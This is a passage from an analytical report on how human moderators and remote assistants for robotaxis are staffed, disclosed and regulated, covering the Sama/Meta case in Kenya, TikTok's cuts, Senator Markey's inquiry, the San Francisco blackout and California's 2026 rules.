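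Meta replied that the moderators had written contracts with Sama. It said it took no part in vendors' recruitment, had no influence over the redundancies, and could not extend contracts it wasn't a party to. Sama supported this account and described the relationship as ordinary outsourcing.

The Court of Appeal overturned the whole ruling in September 2024, in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024). The three appeal judges objected that Justice Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before anyone had tested the evidence. They left the question of who the employer was for the trial, so the 2023 finding is not settled law, but the appeal did not find that Meta wasn't the employer either.

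Meta lost a separate appeal on the same day. It had argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, in which some 185 moderators were by then seeking $1.6 billion (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Kenya's government may not want tighter rules. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion piece about another case, argues that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

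Those jobs can disappear quickly. In April 2026, Sama announced another 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama had said in 2023 that it was giving up moderation, so these workers probably did other work, such as annotation.

### Does liability discourage clients from asking?

If close control can make a client the legal employer, the client has a reason to keep its distance from a vendor's staff, and perhaps to avoid collecting data about them. Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports the moderators, argues that outsourcing lets technology companies treat moderators' working conditions as somebody else's problem. Meta's defence in Kenya relied on its distance from Sama's staff. Meta would have found it harder to say it had nothing to do with Sama's personnel decisions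 if it had received a monthly list of who had joined, resigned or fallen ill.

However, Justice Ongaya's reasoning gives a client little reason to fear that collecting a turnover rate would expose it to liability. He relied on Meta's rules, its use of software to supervise moderators and its role in setting their pay. If worry about liability had determined what Meta collected, the obvious thing to give up would have been the tracking of individual moderators, which is much stronger evidence of control than an annual count of leavers. Nor did it help the companies to provide hardly any evidence about how they divided their responsibilities. Justice Ongaya complained about this and inferred the division from how they behaved.

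Statistics on psychological harm are riskier to hold, because a company that knows how many moderators become ill would struggle to argue that the illness was unforeseeable. Ignorance would still be a weak defence, since the danger of watching killings all day is well known. Justice Ongaya also treated a workplace owner's safety duties as separate from an employer's duties. If the trial court agrees, Meta could owe the moderators a safe digital workspace without being their employer.

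Meta has also said publicly that it audits its vendors. This is in tension with the claim that Meta is distant from the vendors' workers, because an auditor who can check that counsellors are available could also ask how many people resigned last year.

The legal incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains the missing data. Neither side in Kenya described Meta turning down turnover figures for fear of being deemed an employer. Clients may simply have no reason to ask, and a vendor is unlikely to volunteer a bad number that might lose it the contract. This explanation fits the facts at least as well. Lawmakers could address both possibilities by requiring clients to collect site-wide totals and stating that doing so is not evidence of employment.

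### TikTok's cuts

TikTok is a useful test because a company that cuts its own staff can't blame a vendor for missing data. In 2025 it put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk, saying it would concentrate the work in fewer places and rely more on AI. According to LBC, a House of Commons committee asked how those jobs supported moderation and whether TikTok had assessed the risk to users. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty" when it tried to show that the change would not put users at greater risk. TikTok (2026) wrote to the committee again in April 2026, after giving evidence at a hearing.

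By then it was hard to say even how many people had gone. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, puts the 2025 cuts at 300 people in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. The London figure is well below the 400 jobs at risk, possibly because some people kept their jobs or moved to new ones.

Two correct numbers for TikTok's job cuts in Ireland give very different impressions. In July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs there, mostly in trust and safety. Israel puts this at 40% of its Irish staff, which implies a total of about 1,670. Fletcher (2026), in *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, reported a number less than half as large, seemingly because TikTok also planned to create 320 jobs, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).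 The net figure describes the change in the company's size, but it is a good measure of moderation capacity only if the new employees do the same work as the old ones. The union's list of threatened jobs includes those of specialists in child abuse and violent extremism, and of people who know particular languages and markets. An engineer hired to improve the AI might be more useful than any of them, but could not take over reading the same posts.

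Figures elsewhere are even less complete. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, relays that the closure affected moderation staff. In Singapore, an unnamed employee who spoke to AsiaOne estimated that about 20 roles were lost, and TikTok didn't answer when The Straits Times asked for the number for *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TikTok must know how many of its own employees it dismissed in Singapore, but it has not disclosed the figure.

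TikTok usually cites the share of removals made by automation as evidence that AI can take over from moderators. Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automation. This share is a poor measure of what moderators contribute. Suppose they remove 5 million videos a quarter while software removes 95 million, so the automated share is 95%. If the software then removes 195 million, the share rises to 97.5%, even though the moderators remove as many as before. The share also leaves out harmful videos that stayed up.

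To show how capacity had changed, TikTok would need to give the number of items that still go to people, the average handling time and the number of moderators on duty, before and after the cuts. Handling time matters because software tends to take the easy cases first. In the earlier example, 100 moderators receive 9,000 items an hour and spend 36 seconds on each, for a utilisation of 0.9. If AI takes the easier half and the remaining items take 72 seconds each, the moderators have as many hours of work as before. If the company then cuts 40 moderators because the number of items has halved, utilisation rises to 1.5 and the queue grows by 1,500 items an hour.

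## What seven driverless vehicle companies told a US senator about remote staff

Driverless vehicle companies have better workload data than social media platforms publish, because every request for human help passes through software that can log it. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven of these companies about their remote assistants. The seven were Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work on passenger vehicles. All of them replied, and Markey published his findings at the end of March.

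### The questions

The letters from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) contained 14 questions. Markey asked how many assistants each company had at each site, whether any worked abroad, how the company trained them and how long their shifts were. He also asked how often vehicles requested help, how often that help changed the vehicle's plan, and how many vehicles the company allowed per assistant.

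The senator didn't ask how many remote assistants had left or how long the current ones had been in the job, and none of the companies volunteered the information.

The question about numbers was also flawed. The senator asked for the "number of RAOs at each location" (remote assistance operators) without specifying total headcount or the number on duty, so a company could report whichever it preferred.

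### Numbers, sites and employers

Most of the companies did not say how many remote staff they had. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) named the two cities where Aurora's assistants work but did not say how many work there. The table shows what each company put in its letter.

| Company | Number of assistants | Sites | Working hours | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
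| Aurora | Not given | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | 12-hour shifts | Length not given |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | Bootcamp of several days, then supervised practice |
| Motional | Not given | Las Vegas | Not given | About 60 days |
| Nuro | Not given | United States, cities not given | Not given | Length not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Austin; Palo Alto | 7.5 hours in the seat | Length not given |
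| Waymo | About 70 on duty | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Typically 9-hour shifts | Length not given; recertification every six months |
| Zoox | Not given | Several US centres | Not given | Length not given |

Waymo was the only company to give a number, and it also fared worst in the inquiry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey singled it out in three of its five main findings. Some of that criticism is fair, but a company deciding how fully to answer the next such letter would probably notice that the others had suffered very little for being vague.

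Aurora and Tesla said their assistants are their own employees. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, and Waymo supervises them through vendors. It didn't specify who employs the American half.

A vendor in Manila, rather than Waymo, would normally know who had resigned, as Sama did in Nairobi. But Waymo's reply describes individual agent accounts that give access only to the tasks each person has passed a test for. If Waymo records when it opens and closes those accounts, it could estimate turnover at its vendors without asking them. Waymo also randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, which is hard to do without a full list of agents. So it almost certainly knows its headcount, even though it disclosed only the number on duty.

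Markey's main objection to overseas staff is delay. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, and Waymo's Philippine connections are about 100 milliseconds slower than its American ones. Such delays would matter a lot to someone steering a car, but they matter much less to Waymo's agents, who answer questions. The agents take seconds to read a request and respond, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Worst-case delays deserve more attention than averages, and they were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave neither average nor worst-case figures.

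### Licences and training

Waymo's Philippine agents need a Philippine driving licence, English at B2 level (the threshold the European Commission uses for moderators) and training in local American road rules. Markey argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. The other companies require American licences, although Motional exempts a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability.

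A licence is a weak requirement, because most drivers have never had to judge an unfamiliar junction from a few camera views. Whether they can do so depends much more on training. Motional was the only company to give the length of its whole programme, which takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility starts trainees on simulations, then moves them to real vehicles, first on private roads and then on public ones.

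Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Its most experienced agents, all in the United States, handle collisions and talk to the police. Agents who make a mistake lose their certification at once and have to retrain. Separate certification is a sensible way to keep beginners away from hard cases, but Waymo didn't disclose how many agents hold each certification. Without those figures, we can't tell whether 70 people on duty include 60 who can advise on a blocked road or only 20.

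### Shifts and fatigue

Aurora and Tesla counted shift lengths differently. Aurora's 12 hours include lunch and other breaks, while Tesla's 7.5 hours cover only time in the seat. Lunch and two short breaks bring Tesla's shift to about 8.5 hours. With breaks included, the weekly totals are nearly equal. Aurora's assistants alternate between three and four shifts a week, an average of 42 hours, and Tesla's would total about 42.5 hours if they worked five shifts.

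The long shift is still the bigger worry, because an assistant in the eleventh hour of a night shift is likely to be less alert than one in the seventh hour of a day shift. Aurora's trucks must be able to stop safely if nobody answers, so a slow answer from a tired assistant should do little harm, though a wrong answer might still do harm.

May Mobility has the most specific fatigue rules. Its assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, fill in a questionnaire about sleep and sobriety before each shift, and see a manager who decides whether they are fit to start. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they feel tired, and its software passes their work to somebody else. Tesla's policy is less clear. Operators who report fatigue can stop working, but they can also lose their jobs for "drowsy or fatigued driving", so someone who has been struggling for an hour might not know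 which rule applies. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, which seems more likely than Tesla's policy to get honest reports.

(Tesla's use of the word "driving" is accurate. Its operators can take direct control of a stuck car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, so they are sometimes remote drivers. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.)

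### How often the vehicles ask for help

Waymo's reply shows that it knows its request rate. The company tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses these figures with forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many agents it needs. It also measures each agent's handling time. Waymo therefore has all three inputs to the utilisation formula, but it disclosed only the number of people on duty.

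The other companies also record requests. Aurora links every session to the assistant's user ID, May Mobility regularly searches a database of interactions, and Tesla's software assigns each request from a queue. Zoox goes furthest by monitoring utilisation across its centres in real time. If its assistants are getting too busy, it brings in more, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

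Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These shares don't give a request rate, so the total number of interactions could have fallen sharply or not at all. Suppose there were 100 interactions a day in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total would now be between 10 and 11. If they grew to 94, the total would still be 100.

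### The trade secret defence

Waymo classed three kinds of information as confidential: how often its cars ask for help, incidents in which remote advice played a part, and internal policies such as the ratio of operators to vehicles. It argued that competitors could use the request figures to learn how fast its software was improving and how it planned to expand. It also noted that Markey might publish its letter, which would leave the information without legal protection. It added that disclosing the incident records and policies could endanger national security.

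The argument about competition is plausible for detailed figures. A rival that could see requests per mile for every city and month would learn where Waymo's software performs poorly, and perhaps where to launch its own service. A single national average would reveal far less. The argument is weakest for the ratio of vehicles to agents, which anyone can calculate from the fleet size and number of agents on duty that Waymo gave in the same letter.

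Companies that consider the figures trade secrets could also show them in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one site. An auditor with that access could compare requests for assistance with staffing and publish its conclusion without revealing the figures.

May Mobility raised the better objection that companies measure interventions differently, so their rates aren't comparable and could mislead. This is true, and the EU's moderator reports show how much trouble inconsistent measurement causes. But the objection is a reason to have a common definition, which a regulator could write.

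Waymo also claimed that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance" of its driving software. Its cars often request help as a precaution, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. Waymo has a point, because a car that requests help whenever its software is uncertain about a school bus is probably safer than one that never does, and a company under pressure to report a low number could program its cars to make fewer requests.

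However, Markey had anticipated part of this. The same question in his letter asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure excludes the requests Waymo considers unimportant, and Waymo withheld it too. Even if the raw count is a poor measure of the software, it matters for staffing, because agents may have to open a request before they learn that the car no longer needs them.

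Markey replied in his report that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy and that the public deserves to know how much there is. He accused the companies of "hiding key information". In his letter to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), he was milder about the assistants themselves, conceding that they are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

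Markey mostly wanted the request rate to test how autonomous the cars are, rather than whether there are enough people to help them.

### How thinly Waymo's agents are spread

Waymo's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much time its agents have. In February 2026, it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at a time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Many of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. If a third were, each agent would have covered about 29 on the road.

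Trips give a better idea of the work. Keeping 70 posts filled all week takes

70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours

Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 trips per agent-hour, so each trip had about 106 seconds of agent time. Its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, including miles without passengers, which leaves about 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile.

Whether 106 seconds is enough depends on the numbers Waymo withheld. If a typical trip produces two requests and each takes an agent 30 seconds, utilisation is 60 / 106, or about 0.57, which leaves a comfortable margin. With five such requests per trip, utilisation would be about 1.4 and a backlog would grow.

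These are weekly averages, and a Friday evening is much busier than a Tuesday at 4 a.m. Waymo staffs according to demand, so the "approximately 70" may also be an average, with more people on at peak times. Even good forecasts of ordinary demand wouldn't predict an emergency in which hundreds of cars send requests for help at once, as happened in a San Francisco blackout. The 70 are also not interchangeable, because they include the American specialists who deal with collisions.

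Filling the 70 posts takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which would require close to 300 people on 40-hour weeks if nobody took breaks or was ever away. If each agent is available for requests for only 34 of those 40 hours, after breaks, holidays, illness and training, the posts require about 346 people. The 34-hour figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one, and changing it by a few hours doesn't change the headcount much.

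Markey did not ask about turnover, which affects how experienced the agents are. In a workforce that stays at 346, about 48 agents would have less than three months' experience at 60% annual turnover, and about 90 would at 120%. Waymo's certification system should keep most of these new agents away from the hardest requests, but high turnover would leave fewer people qualified to take those requests.

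### Cruise's ratios

A staffing ratio depends heavily on what it counts, as a 2023 dispute about Cruise shows. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco until a serious accident that October, and General Motors later shut the robotaxi business down. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle and they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

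Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the company's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles and that Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

One worker per 15 cars and 1.5 workers per car differ by a factor of more than 20, but both could be right. The lower ratio counted only remote assistants, apparently those on duty. Under the same 34-hour assumption, each post takes about five employees, so Cruise would have employed one assistant for every three or four cars. The higher ratio covered all of Cruise's operations staff, a much larger group than the remote assistants.

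The measures of help are also consistent with each other. If each car needs an assistant 2% of the time, 15 cars keep one assistant busy 30% of the time. At 4% and 20 cars, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. Cruise and a critic could both be telling the truth if the critic said Cruise's cars need help every few miles and Cruise said they drive without help at least 96% of the time.

Waymo's cars may well need help far less often than Cruise's did, but having only 70 agents for 3,000 cars doesn't prove it. Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles for every agent-hour. If they requested help as often as Cruise's did, each agent would receive between 68 and 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds. Agents who typically handle a request in seconds could keep up with that.

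Waymo has had a similar dispute. Markey's letter cites a former remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey called the discrepancy unexplained. The figures probably differ because the official count covered occasions when the software stopped driving, while an assistant can give advice many times a day with the software still in control.

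### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came to a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, has published a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to the agency, the car did the following:

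1. It stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than the human drivers around it, but Waymo holds itself to a higher standard.

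Markey's report rightly used the case to challenge the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can sometimes check advice against what its sensors detect. Waymo has published a video of a car that delays following a suggested path because it has spotted a cyclist about to cross it. But software is in a poor position to notice a wrong answer when it needs a person to settle a fact, as in Austin, where the car asked because it was unsure whether the bus's signals were on.

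So the power to reject advice protects mainly against suggestions that would cause a collision the car can foresee. It protects much less when an assistant misreads a sign or signal. Safety then depends on the assistant's accuracy, which training, experience and workload all affect.

The case gives little support to Markey's concerns about overseas staff. In his report, Markey asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated images. The assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is unlikely. The car was stopped beside a bus whose lights and stop arms stayed on, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference. The NTSB had published the assistant's location four weeks before Markey's report.

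The preliminary account doesn't include the assistant's experience, time on shift or number of requests answered in the previous hour. These facts would help to distinguish one person's slip from a staffing problem, and Waymo's logs should contain most of them. Measuring how often assistants are wrong would also require Waymo to disclose how many school bus questions they answer and how many they get right. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear until 2028.

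### Washington's response since March

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants and promised a bill. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the bill would cover location, delay, qualifications and "robust reporting requirements". His office's later summary of his work on vehicle safety lists the most recent items first and starts with the March report, which suggests that he hadn't yet introduced the bill when his office wrote the summary.

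The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said in January that his earlier AV Safety Data Act would make companies report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The bill doesn't appear to cover staffing, but the mileage would be useful for calculating requests for remote help per mile.

Other politicians have focused on location. In February, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) urged the transport secretary to investigate assistants based abroad. In May, Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported on the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to be in the United States, as Aurora's already are. Location is the easiest of the five measures to legislate on, because a lawmaker can ban foreign sites without knowing how many people work at them or how busy they are.

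NHTSA has the power to ask for more than this. It granted Zoox an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements, so there is a precedent for attaching such conditions to a company's permission to operate. But the agency's more recent efforts have focused on the vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work in July on new requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) covered a separate bill from the same month that would set standards to stop driverless cars obstructing emergency services.

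In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 for a software fix that it said it had finished installing in November. Most of the violations happened after the installation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A thorough investigation of the causes will have to consider remote advice, because in Austin the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer from remote staff.

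*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. St-Pierre also puts the 2,895 vehicles at nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, implying a total of around 3,900. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now cover about 56 vehicles. Waymo has probably hired more agents, or its cars may need less help, but the February letter is already out of date.

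Claims Journal carried a report that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, that would take about 465 agents on duty and 2,300 on the payroll. Waymo expects to need fewer because its requests per mile have been falling. Without the request rate, nobody outside the company can check whether it is cutting staff faster than the software improves.

The most direct proposal on staffing is a revised bill from the city of Washington rather than Congress. It would let the local regulator limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require driving licences, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). To set a ratio, the regulator would first have to decide whether to count parked cars and operators on break. It would also need to know how often each company's vehicles request remote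 help, which all seven companies declined to tell Markey, because a ratio that is safe for cars that need help every five miles could be needlessly strict for cars that need it every five hundred.

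## The San Francisco blackout and California's rules for remote assistants

An operator-to-vehicle ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. This happened to Waymo on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars stopped in the street waiting for advice, while emergency dispatchers waited on hold to get them moved. Four months later, California adopted rules for remote assistants.

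### The evening of 20 December

The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross without help, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its current fleet size.

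Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services:

1. For the first few hours, the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble.
2. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and assistants took longer to respond. A car that has asked for confirmation waits for the answer, so some cars sat at intersections.
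3. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to depots.
4. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo doesn't explain why requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the software's perception less certain, but that is a guess.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, someone had to retrieve the car. (The authority also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.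 The average car made nearly two.)

The count of 1,593 stops is only a rough measure of how badly remote assistance failed. It includes some cars that were just stuck in traffic, and Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait. But the count treats a stop of two and a half minutes the same as one of 40 minutes. Waymo first claimed the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily. At a city hearing in March 2026, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

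### The emergency telephone line

Besides its remote assistants, Waymo has a hotline for police, firefighters and 911 dispatchers, who call it when they need a car moved.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged just under three and a half minutes.

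Even short holds were a problem that evening, because the 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and the dispatcher who called about it was on hold at 5:45 and still at 5:53.

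It isn't clear whether the same people staffed the hotline and remote assistance. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed answers on both. Shared staff would explain that, and Waymo had told Senator Markey that its American specialists talk to the police. But the company also said at the hearing that it had increased training for its hotline dispatchers, which sounds like a separate team.

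The timing suggests the hotline had problems of its own. Dispatchers began calling around 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests from cars, although the city's records don't show how long each caller waited. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when SFMTA says five calls took 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. So hiring more remote assistants might not have connected the dispatchers any faster.

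### How 70 agents fall behind

The Voice of San Francisco reported after the hearing that Waymo has "a cadre of about 70 remote assistants", but 70 is roughly the number on duty nationwide at any one time. Waymo hasn't published how many requests its assistants received during the blackout, so the demand in the following example is invented.

Suppose each request takes an agent two minutes. Seventy agents can then clear 35 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening 25 arrive every minute, and utilisation is about 0.71. A blackout doubles the arrivals to 50 a minute, which pushes utilisation to 1.43. The backlog grows by 15 requests a minute and reaches 450 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point waits

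450 / 35 ≈ 13 minutes

before an agent opens its request.

The delays continue after the surge ends. If arrivals then fall back to 25 a minute, the agents shorten the queue by only 10 requests a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it. If arrivals stay at 50 a minute and the company brings in 30 more agents after the first half-hour, the queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, and each new request waits nine minutes.

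Ordinary variation would almost never cause this. If cars asked for help independently, about 750 requests would arrive in a normal half-hour, with a standard deviation of √750, or about 27. The blackout in the example produces 1,500. A manager with a year of uneventful data could reasonably conclude that 70 agents were enough. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, so their requests are no longer independent, and the average number of agents on duty is a poor guide to whether the company can cope.

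Stalled cars can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a jam like that may mean freeing the cars in the right order, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo's explanation that a spike in requests caused a backlog is true but incomplete, because the published figures don't show why the agents fell behind. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request and each request had taken 30 seconds, the day's requests would have required about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. The answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars may have sent repeated requests or requests about other problems in the gridlock. Far fewer than 70 agents may also have been free and certified to answer this type of question. Waymo could tell from its request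 logs which of these happened.

Most of Waymo's fixes reduce demand. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert. In the example, cutting arrivals from 50 a minute to 30 would prevent the backlog without new hires. The approach is sensible but specific to dark signals, and an earthquake would prompt different requests. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Waymo's representatives declined to say when they would increase capacity.

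### The rules California adopted in April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless vehicles may use the state's roads. It adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the rules for test vehicles, and a companion order from California DMV extends the requirements for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service, such as Waymo's. A company that uses remote assistants must:

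- describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it determines how many agents must be available at a given time;
- assign each request only to an agent with training and certification for that type of request;
- keep a current list of the requests each agent is certified to handle, along with the agent's first name, driving licence number and the jurisdiction that issued the licence;
- send the DMV a revised course outline within ten business days of any material change to the training.

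The first requirement covers some of what Waymo declined to tell Markey, but it requires a company to describe a process, not give a number. A company could arguably comply by writing that it staffs according to forecast demand. The rule sets no minimum and doesn't mention emergencies, though an official who read such a description could at least ask what the company assumed about blackouts in its forecast.

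Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case has to describe what triggers a request for help, the response times, the average and maximum delay on the connection, and how the company trains its remote staff. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no figures for delay, but would have to give them to the DMV to run driverless vehicles in California.

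Response times are the most useful item here for judging workload, but the DMV asks for them as part of a "broad summary", so a company might provide only its average for a normal day. Connection delay can't replace them, because on 20 December it could have been a normal quarter of a second while a car waited many minutes for an agent to become free.

The requirements are stricter for remote drivers. A company must explain to the DMV how it will prevent driver fatigue, and each driver must have held a licence for the past three years with a good record. Assistants need only a valid licence, and the rules have no equivalent clause on fatigue for them. The DMV has confirmed that foreign licences count, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines.

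### Thirty seconds to answer the telephone

Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to staff an emergency line so that someone answers within 30 seconds, and a 53-minute hold would break this rule.

The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle but doesn't have to be a remote assistant. The DMV's definition of remote operations support also includes customer support and dispatching. Companies must separately have staff who can immobilise a car or get it moved, but the rule sets no time limit for reaching them. A company could therefore hire enough telephone operators to answer every call promptly and still leave a firefighter waiting a long time for someone who can immobilise the car or get it moved.

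There is also no time limit for answering the cars' requests for help, so the rule would have helped the dispatchers on 20 December but would not have made Waymo answer its cars any faster.

### Must companies name their assistants?

The documents around the new rules seem to conflict on whether a company must tell the DMV who its remote assistants are. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the January 2026 draft, appears to delete such a duty. It prints the old and new wording together, and the old wording defines a "designee" as someone the manufacturer has identified to the department. But in June, the California State Assembly briefing told legislators that manufacturers "must make DMV aware of who their remote assistants are".

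The briefing is wrong about remote assistants. Under the adopted text, a company must give the DMV the full name and licence number of every remote driver, and each driver needs a permit. The section on remote assistants requires neither, though the company must keep their names and licence numbers in its own records. The briefing probably confuses the two jobs, since it omits the naming duty from its account of remote drivers and says that assistants must be certified for their "remote driving task". The definition deleted from the draft concerned test drivers, so its removal is little evidence about remote assistants.

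One clause in the adopted text requires a company to file a form and pay $70 to remove a remote assistant from its testing permit, which would make sense only if the permit listed assistants. But the matching clause on adding to a permit covers only vehicles and remote drivers, so the removal clause looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

The DMV receives remote drivers' names, so it can count them and roughly estimate how many have left by comparing successive applications. It can't do this for remote assistants, who do nearly all of Waymo's remote work.

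### What the state and the public can see

The table shows what the rules provide on each of the five measures for remote assistants.

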